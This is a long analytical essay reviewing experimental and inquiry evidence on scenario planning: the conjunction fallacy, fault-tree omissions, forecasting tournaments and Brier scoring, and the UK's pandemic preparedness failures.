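A combination of events can never be more probable than any one of its parts, because every case in which A and B both happen is also a case in which B happens. Judging the combination more probable is the conjunction fallacy. In the best-known example, from Tversky and Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had taken part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. The great majority ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller", because Linda resembles a feminist and the added detail made the description seem to fit her better.

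Scenarios depend more on cause and effect than on resemblance, and other problems in the same paper test how causal links affect judgments of probability. In one, 115 students were asked whether a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to have had at least one heart attack, or to have had at least one and be over 55. The second option is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more probable, but 58 per cent chose it. When the question paired one man's heart attacks with a different man's being over 55, which removed the link between age and heart attacks, errors fell to 29 per cent, so the link seems to account for about half of the mistakes.

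Adding a motive also makes a scenario seem more likely. Students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked the police's possible conclusions by likelihood. When the list included "killed one of his employees", 23 per cent ranked this as more likely than his being a drug addict. The share rose to 50 per cent when the item read "killed one of his employees to prevent him from talking to the police", even though the added motive cannot make the killing more likely, since he might have killed an employee for some other reason.

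Tversky and Kahneman then studied forecasts. In April 1982 they asked 245 students at the University of British Columbia about events in the following year. That July they put similar questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many used scenarios. Half of each group estimated the probability of an event on its own, and the other half estimated the probability of the same event together with a possible cause. The figures are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers.

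| Event in 1983 | Judged by | Event alone | Event with a cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% (an earthquake in California) |
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% (Russia invades Poland) |
| US oil consumption falls by 30 per cent | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% (oil prices rise dramatically) |

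Professional experience evidently did not prevent the error. *Conjunction Fallacy*, an online essay on the experiment, notes that each group saw only one of the two statements, so nobody was prompted to read "suspension" as "suspension without an invasion". If the forecasters had read it that way, they would have made no error.

Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people naturally ask how likely the effect would be if the cause occurred, and that the answer to this easier question raises their estimate of the chance that both will happen. They think the oil question produced a smaller difference because a large fall in consumption already makes people think of higher prices. In their crime problems, too, adding a motive was most likely to raise the estimate when the motive explained the act, seemed fairly likely in itself and wasn't obvious. Good scenario writers look for such causes, so the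 scenarios that planners admire most may also inflate estimates the most.

Under the conjunction rule, the two estimates in each row of the table cannot both be right, but the rule does not show which one is wrong. Reading about an invasion of Poland may have made forecasters overestimate the danger. Or those who judged the suspension alone may have forgotten that Russia might invade Poland and given too low a figure, an error the story would have corrected. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because nobody knows the true probabilities. If the second explanation is right, the story improved the forecasters' estimate of one danger but left their estimates of the others unchanged. Someone dividing a budget between dangers could still end up worse off.

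Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible, or help set bounds on an estimate, but they object to using scenarios as the main way of judging probabilities.

Wright and Goodwin connect the same problem to the simulation heuristic, which makes easily imagined events seem more likely, especially when each causes the next. An experiment in *Judgment under Uncertainty* shows that ease of imagining can mislead people even without a story. Participants estimated how many committees could be formed from ten people, and their median answer was 70 for committees of two but 20 for committees of eight. The correct answer is 45 in both cases, because choosing two people also chooses the eight left over, but pairs are easier to picture. *Judgment under Uncertainty* applies the point to an expedition, which seems extremely dangerous if someone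 describes many vivid mishaps, and much safer than it is if the real dangers are hard to think of.

Wright and Goodwin also cite a concern from the management scholars Mark Healey and Gerard Hodgkinson that planners who build stories out of what they already believe may strengthen those beliefs by imagining them. That would be a serious fault in a method meant to loosen them. The experiments on floods and invasions cannot test for this effect, because the experimenters wrote the stories and the participants only read them.

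### Missing branches that nobody notices

Planners who distrust stories can use a structured list of what might go wrong, such as an engineer's fault tree. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (2012), in research first published in 1978, tested how well people notice gaps in such a tree. Theirs listed reasons a car might not start, including a weak battery, a defective fuel system and "all other problems". Different versions had between four and eight branches.

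In one comparison, some experienced garage mechanics saw a tree with seven main branches and divided 100 imagined cars that would not start among them. Other mechanics did the same with a tree from which the researchers had removed three branches. They should have put the cars that belonged on the missing branches under "all other problems", but that branch grew by far fewer cars than the missing branches had held. Both the mechanics and a group of college students were, in the researchers' words, "quite insensitive to what had been left out".

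A working mechanic would have dealt with the missing faults many times, and the tree even had a branch reserved for them. If mechanics overlook familiar faults when a diagram leaves them out, planners are unlikely to allow enough for causes that nobody has ever seen. Any figure people put in the "other" row of a risk table is therefore probably too low. The hospital group that dropped the cyberattack from its four stories would have done no better with a list that left it out.

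The result is equally a problem for critics and defenders of scenarios, because it concerns a list of routes to disaster rather than a single chain of events. A fault tree would show more routes at once than the four hospital stories do, but people would treat the tree as complete when it was not.

Presenting one branch of the tree as two also made that fault seem more important, so a team could make a danger look larger just by giving it two scenarios. But adding detail, either to the whole tree or to some of its branches, had only small effects. Detail alone does not seem to make a danger look much larger, although it did in the forecasting experiment, where the detail was a cause.

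Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, set out to test three explanations for why people fail to move the missing faults to "all other problems". The most familiar, availability, is that people do not think of a fault unless something reminds them of it. The second, ambiguity, is that the borders between branches may be unclear, so a mechanic files a missing fault under a branch that is still there. The third, credibility, is that people may trust the tree and assume that whoever drew it included everything important.

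The remedy depends on the explanation. If the problem is ambiguity, better-defined categories would deal with it. If the problem is misplaced trust, it should worry officials who receive a finished risk assessment more than the planning group that wrote it, because a group that draws its own tree has less reason to trust it blindly. If faults do not come to mind, the group that builds the tree is as likely to miss them as its readers are.

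### Explaining an event as if it had happened

In 1989 the psychologists Edward Russo, Deborah Mitchell and Nancy Pennington studied another way of bringing causes to mind. They asked people to explain past and future events, and told some participants that the outcome was certain. Those participants gave longer explanations that included more specific events. Certainty affected the explanations more than whether the event was past or future.

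This gives some support to planners who start by assuming that the disaster has already happened and then ask why, as several later methods do. The hospital director might learn more from her colleagues by asking "we turned ambulances away last Christmas; what went wrong?" than "could we ever turn ambulances away?" But longer explanations are not necessarily more accurate, and the researchers compared explanations without checking whether people had found the real causes. Explaining a disaster more fully may also make it seem more likely, for the reasons that the flood and invasion examples illustrate. Assuming that the disaster has happened therefore seems more useful for finding causes to investigate than for judging how probable they are.

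### Two experiments that seem to disagree

Scenario planning involves working through several contrasting futures, which is very different from reading one sentence about an invasion of Poland. Two much-cited experiments, by Paul Schoemaker in 1993 and by Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek in 1996, came closer to the real method. According to Derbyshire and colleagues, participants in both experiments estimated the future value of something, assuming business would continue as usual. They then gave a high and a low value between which they were 90 per cent sure the true value would fall. They did this before and after a simulated scenario exercise, and the researchers used the width of the range to measure how uncertain they felt.

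Schoemaker found that the exercise widened people's ranges. Defenders of scenarios count this in its favour, with good reason, because people's ranges are usually too narrow and widening them normally helps. *Judgment under Uncertainty* reviewed studies in which people chose limits that should have contained the truth 98 per cent of the time. In most of these studies, the truth fell outside the limits for about 30 per cent of the questions.

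Wright and Goodwin cite Kuhn and Sniezek's experiment as evidence that building scenarios may produce "increased, but inappropriate, confidence" in one's ability to anticipate the future. On the face of it, this is the opposite of the other exercise's effect, which was to make people less sure.

The two findings may be compatible, because a person can feel more confident while giving a wider range. The title of Kuhn and Sniezek's paper distinguishes confidence from uncertainty and refers to the "differential effects" of presenting scenarios. Before a workshop, the hospital director might expect between 400 and 1,200 seriously ill patients and admit that she is guessing. Afterwards she might say between 200 and 2,000, and feel that she now understands what drives the number. The wider range could lead her to prepare for a worse winter, but her greater confidence could lead her to stop looking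 for possibilities outside that range.

The choice of scenarios could also matter. Scenarios with very different endings give people a reason to widen their range in both directions, whereas a single scenario, or several with similar endings, gives them a reason to settle on one outcome. Chermack and colleagues' claim that contrasting scenarios offset overconfidence would fit this pattern, but two experiments that differ in several ways cannot confirm the pattern.

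Schoemaker's result is also weaker than its fame suggests. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023), in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, point out that his participants were business students and that some of the questions, such as one about the number of medals won at a coming Olympics, had nothing to do with management. He did not assign people to groups at random, so something other than the scenarios may have changed their answers.

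He attributed the effect to the conjunction fallacy. A high or low value that once looked absurd becomes believable when a story leads up to it, so people widen their range to include it. If he is right, scenario planning works by using the bias that worries Yudkowsky, the pull of a good story, to correct another bias, the habit of giving ranges that are too narrow.

Attempts to confirm this have failed. In 2015, Phadnis and colleagues ran three experiments on how scenario planning affects experts' judgements about long-range investments. They used a different scenario process and did not find the effect. Derbyshire and his co-authors report that their attempt also failed, and conclude that scenario planning may not work through the conjunction fallacy.

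Their reasoning is somewhat at odds with their argument, elsewhere in the same paper, that nobody should expect an experiment on scenarios to give the same result with different people in a different setting. If that argument is right, a failure to reproduce Schoemaker's finding should not count heavily against it. They answer that a real effect should still turn up more often than not. That is fair, but two failures are little evidence of how often an effect turns up. For now there is little reason to rely on the claim that scenario exercises widen people's ranges, and not much more reason to dismiss it.

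### "Probable", "plausible" and "surprising"

In stage 4 of intuitive logics, planners propose extreme but "plausible" outcomes. In the most detailed recent experiment, Derbyshire and colleagues (2025) compared the word "plausible" with "probable" and "surprising".

The participants were 264 native English speakers with university degrees, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They were 37 years old on average, and about a third had a master's degree or a doctorate. Each was paid £3 for roughly twenty minutes. After a short training session, they studied cause-and-effect diagrams on two topics, deaths from COVID-19 in England and house prices in the United Kingdom. For each topic, they saw a neutral diagram, one that led to a high outcome and one that led to a low outcome.

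They also saw the figures for August 2021, 2,989 deaths that month and a median house price of £264,244. They then gave a high and a low value for deaths in February 2022 and for house prices in August 2022. A third had to give "probable" values, a third "plausible" ones and a third "surprising" ones. Each person saw a simple diagram for one topic and a more complex diagram for the other. The main measure was the distance between the high and low values.

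| Average distance between high and low values | "Probable" | "Plausible" | "Surprising" |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID deaths, simple diagram | 5,123 | 4,032 | 39,935 |
| COVID deaths, complex diagram | 5,172 | 10,739 | 10,120 |
| House prices, simple diagram | £66,413 | £100,123 | £174,251 |
| House prices, complex diagram | £85,378 | £82,857 | £212,619 |

For house prices, asking for "surprising" values clearly produced wider ranges. With the simple diagram, people asked for "probable" values gave an average low of about £233,000 and an average high of about £299,000, while those asked for "surprising" values gave about £192,000 and £366,000. Researchers often express such differences as Cohen's d, which is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The "surprising" ranges were wider than the "plausible"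 ones by 0.66 and the "probable" ones by 0.85.

For COVID deaths the effect was much smaller, at 0.29 and 0.33, and is less reliable. "Surprising" produced a wider range than "plausible" only with the simple diagram. With the complex one, its range was slightly narrower than for "plausible", though still about twice as wide as for "probable". The "surprising" answers to the simple diagram also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 124,269, about three times the average. Only about 44 people gave those answers, so three of them naming figures of around half a million deaths would be enough to produce a similar average and spread, even if everyone else had answered much as the "probable" group did.

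The statistical tests were also lenient. The reported p-values match one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. One-tailed tests are defensible here because the researchers did predict a direction, but they halve the p-value. With a two-tailed test, the p-value for the difference between "surprising" and "plausible" for COVID deaths would be about 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

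### Do people treat "plausible" as "probable"?

According to the summary of the 2025 study, "probable" and "plausible" values did not differ significantly. In the results section, however, "plausible" gave a wider range than "probable" for house prices (d = 0.27, p = 0.039), though a two-tailed test would raise the p-value to about 0.08. The difference for COVID deaths was not significant, even though people with the complex diagram gave "plausible" ranges twice as wide as "probable" ones. The answers varied so much that a difference of this size could easily be chance. Failing to find a difference in such noisy data is poor evidence that the two words mean the same.

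The researchers also asked participants how well eleven statements, such as "likely to happen" and "follows from an understandable and compelling story", fitted the word they had been given. They then used factor analysis to group statements that people answered in similar ways. The statements about probability and plausibility formed a single group among participants given "surprising", but separate groups among those given "plausible" or "probable". The researchers therefore write in the paper's discussion that some participants distinguished less between probability and plausibility, which is a more cautious claim than the one in the summary.

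A milder form of the practical criticism of intuitive logics still holds. Replacing "probable" with "plausible" may broaden people's thinking a little, but nothing here suggests a large effect. The high values, which matter most to somebody preparing for a catastrophe, did not differ significantly between the two wordings on either topic.

### Complexity, and what a wider range is worth

The researchers did not find that more complex diagrams widened the ranges on either topic. They had expected wider ranges because they thought a more tangled set of causes would leave more room for extreme results. They suggest that complexity may have opposing effects, since it could reveal how consequences build on one another but could also make a diagram so hard to follow that people fall back on past experience.

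A simpler possibility is that the two coronavirus diagrams were too similar. The complex one had eight boxes and the simple one six, and the only additions were a vaccine-resistant variant and foreign travel. Participants rated the complex diagram as more complex, at 5.1 on a seven-point scale against 3.6, but adding two boxes is a weak test of whether tracing causes broadens people's thinking. The result is therefore only slight evidence against scenarios with long causal stories.

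A more basic objection to the main finding is that the experiment partly tested whether participants understood the wording of the question. People asked for a surprising house price will name a more extreme one than people asked for a probable price, because that is what the words mean. A participant could write down half a million deaths, understand why that number was surprising, and still expect something close to 3,000.

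A wider range is more likely to contain whatever happens, and the authors argue that this would reduce surprises. But a range from nobody to the entire population would always contain the number of deaths and would be useless to a hospital. To learn whether the prompt improves judgement, researchers would have to compare the ranges with what happened and penalise needless width, as forecasting tournaments do. The study measured how extreme people's answers were, but not whether they were accurate or whether anyone would prepare differently because of them.

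Even so, the prompt is easy to add and could help with a narrower problem. The hospital director removed the figure of 10,000 seriously ill patients at stage 4 because the rules required her to keep only what was plausible. If the rules call for a surprising figure, she may keep it, and the group will at least have to discuss it. Whether that discussion achieves anything depends on the later stages, which the experiment did not include.

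### Students, volunteers and an absent plan

Few people in any of these experiments plan for a living. Psychologists mostly tested students, and the 2025 study used paid volunteers. The main exceptions are the forecasters in Istanbul, the experts in the investment experiments and the mechanics, whose expertise was in cars.

In a 2023 paper, Derbyshire and colleagues explain why this is hard to change. Ideally, researchers would draw managers at random from the people who use scenarios, then randomly assign them to do an exercise or not. No study of scenario planning has done both. Within one company the two groups would talk to each other, and few firms would choose at random which executives help set strategy. In 2013 Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf randomly assigned participants to a full scenario process, a partial one or none, but the participants were graduate management students.

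How much the choice of participants matters depends on the finding. The conjunction fallacy appeared in both students and professionals, and mechanics neglected missing branches as students did, so those two results probably apply to planners. Derbyshire and colleagues defend the use of online volunteers by citing a comparison of 20 survey experiments, in which volunteers and representative samples of the public responded similarly. That is reassuring about how people react to the wording of a question, but less so about how colleagues behave in a workshop, where they argue for two days about a business they know well. There, an outsider may name a missing cause or a senior manager may talk everyone out of an extreme figure, influences that are absent when someone answers alone at a computer.

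The 2025 paper estimates that a proper test would need several hundred knowledgeable and motivated people, divided into comparable teams that all work on the same problem for several days. The earlier paper proposes a more modest approach of studying a real exercise in one company and then repeating it in others.

The experiments measured probabilities, explanations and ranges. None gave people an emergency plan and counted the faults they found, so none tested the central claim made by defenders of scenario planning, that a concrete story helps people find flaws they would miss in an abstract discussion. A direct test would not be difficult to design. Researchers could plant a dozen faults in a hospital's emergency plan and give it to several teams. Some teams would write a step-by-step story of one bad winter, others would work through a list of essential functions, and the researchers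 would count the faults each team found. They would also need to record how many of those faults mattered only in a bad winter and how many would also matter in a cyberattack.

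## What happened when forecasts were scored

In a forecasting tournament, researchers can check people's estimates against what later happened, which most laboratory experiments on scenarios did not attempt. The psychologist Philip Tetlock was involved in the two best-known tests of scenarios that used this kind of check, and their results seem to conflict. People trained in scenario thinking became slightly more accurate in one test, but experts who worked through detailed scenarios became less accurate in the other.

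### The Brier score

Tournaments usually measure accuracy with the Brier score. The forecaster gives a probability to each possible outcome. Once the result is known, the outcome that happened counts as 1 and the others as 0, and the score is the sum of the squared differences between the probabilities and these values. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 2. If the hospital director gives a 90 per cent chance that her wards will be full by January and they are, she scores (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)², or 0.02. If they aren't, she scores (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)², or 1.62. Somebody who answers 50 per cent to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

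Squaring the errors penalizes confident mistakes heavily and rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes that an event is 70 per cent likely can expect an average score (lower is better) of 0.42 if she says so, 0.5 if she says 50 per cent and 0.6 if she says 100 per cent.

### A trial of scenario training

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, sponsored a series of forecasting tournaments among five university teams. One team, the Good Judgment Project, ran experiments as part of its entry. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports the first two years. The project began with 2,246 people, all with at least a bachelor's degree. Of these, 653 traded in a prediction market, where people buy and sell bets on events. The other 1,593 estimated the probability of events such as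 Silvio Berlusconi leaving office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012.

The researchers randomly assigned these 1,593 people to no training, scenario training or probability training. Each course took about 45 minutes. Some people forecast alone, some worked alone but could see the spread of other people's answers, and some belonged to online teams of up to 25.

Probability training taught people to ask how often similar events had happened before, average several estimates and watch for errors such as overconfidence. Scenario training taught them to think of new futures, consider more possibilities and draw decision trees. It also taught them to avoid predicting too much change or giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100 per cent. Collins adds in *Better forecasting* that the course covered driving forces and best and worst cases. This resembles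 the early stages of intuitive logics, when a group is still listing possibilities, and did not train people to tell one story from beginning to end.

Both courses improved people's forecasts. Because people chose which questions to answer, the researchers compared each score with the average for the same question. By this measure, people with scenario training did better than those with no training (p < 0.001), and people with probability training did better than those with scenario training (p = 0.026). The unadjusted scores, for questions that stayed open for at least a month, show the size of the differences.

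| Average Brier score in the first year | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, first week | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Alone, middle two weeks | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Alone, last week | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Seeing others' answers, first week | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Seeing others' answers, middle two weeks | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Seeing others' answers, last week | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
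| In a team, first week | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| In a team, middle two weeks | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| In a team, last week | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

Averaging each column gives an error of 0.36 with no training, 0.34 with scenario training and 0.31 with probability training, so scenario training cut the error by about 5 per cent and probability training by about 13. Most of the benefit of scenario training came in the first week. It almost disappeared in the middle weeks, and in the last week teams with scenario training did slightly worse than teams with no training. Listing possibilities may help most before the news has ruled many of them out, but the differences are too small to be sure.

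The trial also cannot show which part of the course worked. The warnings about too much change and impossible totals could have improved people's scores even if they imagined no new futures. *Using scenarios to forecast outcomes of a refugee crisis* (Wicke, 2019), a smaller study of brainstormed scenarios, found that average accuracy was 45 per cent regardless of how many forecasts people made.

The project dropped scenario training after the first year, so the evidence for it comes from 85 questions. The project kept probability training. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that less than an hour of this training improved accuracy by 6 to 11 per cent across four years of tournaments.

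### Tetlock's experts and the break-up of Canada

Tetlock had tested scenarios earlier, in research he published as *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007), in *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*, he had collected 82,361 forecasts by 2003 from 284 people who commented or gave advice on politics and economics for a living. He divided them by style of thinking into "foxes", who draw on many ideas and tolerate uncertainty, and "hedgehogs", who interpret the world through one favourite theory. Foxes were usually more accurate, although simple statistical rules did at least as well.

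Tetlock then put some of these experts through scenario exercises on the possible break-up of Canada and on Japan's economy. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, by Collins, describes the Canadian exercise. Tetlock split the question of whether Quebec would leave into many branches, which combined separatist election victories, referendum results, economic downturns and different degrees of acrimony. The experts gave a probability to each branch.

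The probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes cannot add up to more than 1. The experts' probabilities added up to 1 for the simple question, but to 1.58 on average for the branches. Among foxes, the average for the branches was 2.09. The experts had judged each branch by how believable it was, without keeping track of how much probability they had already given to the others.

LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter summary of *Expert Political Judgment* reports that more detail made the problem worse. Imagining a scenario also raised the probability people assigned to it more among specialists than among people outside their field, and more for stories of change than for stories of continuity. Econlib (2006) notes that foxes who specialised in the topic were affected most. Hedgehogs were less affected because they tended to dismiss scenarios that did not fit their theory.

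Tetlock also had the experts adjust their answers to total 1, but a distortion remained because the exercise had raised their estimates for change by a larger proportion than their estimates for continuity. Suppose a fox first gives Canada a 20 per cent chance of breaking up and an 80 per cent chance of staying together. After the exercise, her scenarios for a break-up total 80 per cent and those for staying together total 78 per cent. Scaling these back to 100 per cent puts the chance of a break-up at 51 per cent. Canada stayed together, so her Brier score worsens from 0.08 to 0.51. These figures are invented, but Collins reports that the real foxes' accuracy also fell, to the hedgehogs' level. Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* adds that the hedgehogs' scores did not change.

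This is better evidence for Yudkowsky's worry about vivid stories than the laboratory experiment on floods and invasions, in which nobody could say whether the higher or the lower estimate was wrong, but it is still thin. LeCompte calls the findings on accuracy limited, and they come from only two topics. In later work Tetlock treated Quebec's secession as something that nearly happened, and if it had happened, the same exercise would have made the foxes' forecasts look more accurate.

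The Good Judgment Project taught people general habits and then left them to forecast, while Tetlock's experts had to work through many detailed scenarios about the question they were answering. The project, which Tetlock helped to lead, also warned its trainees about the error his experts had made. Together, the results suggest that considering more possibilities can slightly improve forecasts if their probabilities add up to 100 per cent, and that estimating the probability of detailed scenarios one at a time can make forecasts worse.

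### Forecasts over twenty-five years

The tournament's questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and few concerned catastrophes, although *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments* lists pandemics among their subjects. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, reports a longer test. Tetlock asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997 how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged whether borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. The last of these forecast periods ended in 2022.

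The researchers used a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 1, half the range of the tournament's scale. On nuclear weapons, specialists averaged 0.034 and other forecasters 0.057. The specialists even beat a formula that gave every country the true average rate of change, which nobody could have known in advance. On borders, specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, so expertise made little difference. Some forecasts can therefore be useful decades ahead, but expertise does not guarantee that they will be.

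Tetlock and his colleagues could score the forecasts because they had dozens of comparable cases, and the events in question happened in some of them. Over 25 years, change occurred in 12 per cent of the nuclear questions and 23 per cent of the border questions. The researchers chose slow-moving matters that were neither hopeless nor too easy to predict.

A 10 per cent risk in every five-year period adds up to 41 per cent over 25 years (1 − 0.9⁵). Most people who began at 10 per cent or more gave later figures lower than such compounding implies, a weakness that matters for rare dangers. People made the same kind of error in the marble bets, but these forecasts were about real countries.

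Forecasts about nuclear war were harder to score. In 1997 the specialists put the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat at 5 per cent over ten years and 11 per cent over 25. The others said 13 and 18 per cent. None was used, so the specialists had the better (lower) score, 0.01 against 0.06. If one had been used in the first ten years, the specialists would have scored 0.85 and the others 0.73. Forecasters who give a catastrophe the lowest probability will have the best scores until it happens. The specialists may have been right about the danger, but 25 years without a nuclear attack is weak evidence of that.

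### Why scores say little about a one-in-a-thousand risk

Two forecasters could disagree tenfold about the chance of a rare disaster and have almost the same Brier score. Suppose the true chance of a disaster next year is one in 1,000. On the tournament's scale, a forecaster who says one in 100 will do worse on average than one who says one in 1,000, but only by 2 × (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.00016. The average gap between forecasters with scenario training and those with no training was about a hundred times larger.

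Tetlock and colleagues recommend scoring forecasts of catastrophes by the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. If the disaster occurs, a forecast of one in 100 scores 4.6, one in 1,000 scores 6.9, and a forecast of zero receives an infinite penalty. This gives forecasters a strong reason not to dismiss a danger entirely, but they receive the large penalties only after a disaster. Even if all 199 questions in the tournament's first two years had concerned separate one-in-a-thousand events, the chance that none of them happened would have been 82 per cent.

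The long-range study could not have recorded such small risks anyway, because its forecasters answered in steps of 10 per cent and rounded anything below 5 per cent to zero. Zeros made up 65 per cent of their answers.

Skill at forecasting ordinary events may not carry over to rare ones. Goodwin and Wright observe in *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events* that weather forecasters judge probabilities well partly because they soon learn whether it rained. A life insurer may wait twenty years to discover that accepting a customer was a mistake, and somebody who judges the risk of a nuclear accident may never find out whether they were right. Habits that improve a forecaster's average score can also worsen the score when an exceptional event happens. In September 2011 the Good Judgment Project asked whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China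 Sea would kill at least one civilian by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at about 20 per cent, roughly the historical rate, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer, which counted as such a clash. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone.

Goodwin and Wright describe a partial solution to the shortage of data. An analyst can break a rare event into the more common events that would lead to it, estimate the probability of each from past records, and multiply those probabilities. Forecasts of the steps could be scored one by one, like the dated claims in a story such as AI 2027. A good record on the steps would give some support to the estimate for that chain, but it would not show that the analyst had chosen the right chain or found the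 others.

### A better plan with the same forecast

A Brier score depends only on the forecast probabilities and the outcome, so it cannot measure improvements in a plan. If the hospital director gives a terrible winter a 5 per cent chance both before and after writing a story about it, her score will be the same, even if writing the story led her to train the nurses needed to operate her ventilators.

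Some experimental evidence suggests that scenarios can change choices in this way. Phadnis and colleagues (2014) tested long-range investment decisions and did not reproduce Schoemaker's wider ranges. They found no overall change in experts' confidence after the experts used several scenarios, but the experts came to prefer more flexible investments. Flexibility is usually worth having when the future is uncertain, although a preference for it does not prove that the choices were better. The same experiments also support the critics, because experts judged an investment more favourably after a scenario in which it proved useful. A planner who reads only one scenario may therefore favour whatever suits that scenario.

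The director needs to know how likely the terrible winter is before she can decide how much to spend preparing for it, and Tetlock's exercises suggest that writing the story may raise her estimate. In *A Better Crystal Ball*, Scoblic and Tetlock (2021) propose combining scenarios with estimates of how probable each one is. This would give planners the number they need, but people who estimate the probabilities just after writing the stories may set them too high, as the foxes did. The director could reduce this risk by recording her estimate before writing the story, or by asking colleagues who have not read it for theirs. If she later wants to raise her estimate, she should be able to point to a fact she had overlooked.

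## What inquiries found when plans met real disasters

A disaster can show whether a plan works, which a forecasting score cannot, and governments often appoint an inquiry after a bad one. Inquiries examine real planners with limited budgets and other work to do, a group that experimenters have rarely managed to study. They have found three kinds of failure. Some planners prepared for an event that was too mild or of the wrong kind. Others rehearsed something very close to what later happened but did little about what they had learned. Still others used one scenario to represent a whole class of dangers and never asked what the other dangers in that class would require.

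British preparation for pandemics is the best-documented case. Hallett (2024), who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded in its first findings, *Module 1 report*, that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Much of her evidence points to a slightly different mistake, treating influenza as a stand-in for every pandemic.

### How officials chose the worst case

Until the pandemic, the Civil Contingencies Secretariat in the Cabinet Office compiled the government's national risk assessments. It grouped similar risks and represented each group with one reasonable worst-case scenario. The responsible department estimated that scenario's likelihood and harm. The two main requirements were that a scenario be likely enough (in 2014 and 2016, at least a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening within five years) and that its consequences be representative, so that a plan for it would also work for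 the rest of the group.

The system was attractive because an emergency planner in a county council has no time to read thirty versions of a flood scenario. The secretariat also told readers not to treat the scenarios as predictions. But Dame Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the British response to the 2009 swine flu pandemic, had already warned in 2010 that people might mistake the worst case for a forecast.

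A coronavirus pandemic was surely likely enough to include, since two dangerous coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, had appeared since 2002. It was left out because officials grouped new infections into two scenarios, one for pandemic influenza and one for everything else, and assumed that outbreaks in the second group would stay small.

| Risk assessment | Deaths from pandemic influenza | Deaths from any other emerging infection |
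|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

In 2019 the larger figure was 4,100 times the smaller one, and no scenario lay between them. The two figures also rest on opposite assumptions about countermeasures. For influenza, officials assumed that half the population would fall ill and that 2.5 per cent of those people would die. They left out any countermeasures, saying their effects would be hard to predict. For other infections, they assumed that basic contact tracing would bring the outbreak under control. Much of the difference between the two figures may therefore come from comparing an unchecked epidemic with a quickly contained outbreak, and little of it from the diseases themselves.

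The small figure of 200 came from the SARS outbreak of 2002 and 2003, in which the UK had one confirmed case. In 2013 an expert committee told the health department that a similar outbreak was probable, but that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything beyond that. The department still based its scenario only on SARS. Planners who saw the figure had no reason to suspect that the experts had not estimated how much worse an outbreak could be.

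Leaving countermeasures out of a scenario can be good practice if officials then test policies against it, as GO-Science intended with its AI scenarios. Hallett found that officials never properly did this for influenza. Instead, they treated an estimate of deaths without any intervention as the number the country had to be ready to manage.

### From the scenario to the stockpile

The health department's only pandemic strategy, published in 2011, began from the same scenario. The department thought it would almost certainly be impossible to contain a new virus, either in the country where it emerged or when it reached the UK. It aimed to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in the first 15 weeks. Healthy people would carry on with their lives as far as possible, and the government would rely on them to follow advice voluntarily. Ministers abandoned the strategy almost as soon as Covid-19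 arrived and imposed a national lockdown that no department had planned.

Matt Hancock, the health secretary at the time, told the inquiry that his predecessors had left him a strategy for dealing with a disaster when he needed one for preventing it. He thought this a much bigger error than planning for influenza instead of a coronavirus. Sir Christopher Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, partly agreed. He said officials had thought too little about how to stop a pandemic, but they also needed a plan for when everything else had failed.

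The scenario also determined what the government bought. Hallett (2026), in *Module 5 Report*, describes the national stockpile of masks, gloves and other protective equipment. The health department wanted it to last 15 weeks, the expected length of one influenza wave, and intended it only for hospital staff treating patients with symptoms. The first wave of Covid-19 lasted about six months. People without symptoms spread the virus, so staff also needed protection from patients who seemed well. The department had expected care homes and family doctors to buy their own supplies, but they needed equipment at the same time as hospitals worldwide.

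Testing followed the same pattern. Public Health England, the agency responsible, planned to test people for surveillance and research, and to trace the contacts of at most a few hundred cases. Four special centres for dangerous airborne infections had eight beds between them. British scientists developed a reliable test in January 2020. But by March, a lack of coordinated laboratory capacity had halted widespread community testing, according to Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*, a news summary of the inquiry's November 2026 report on testing.

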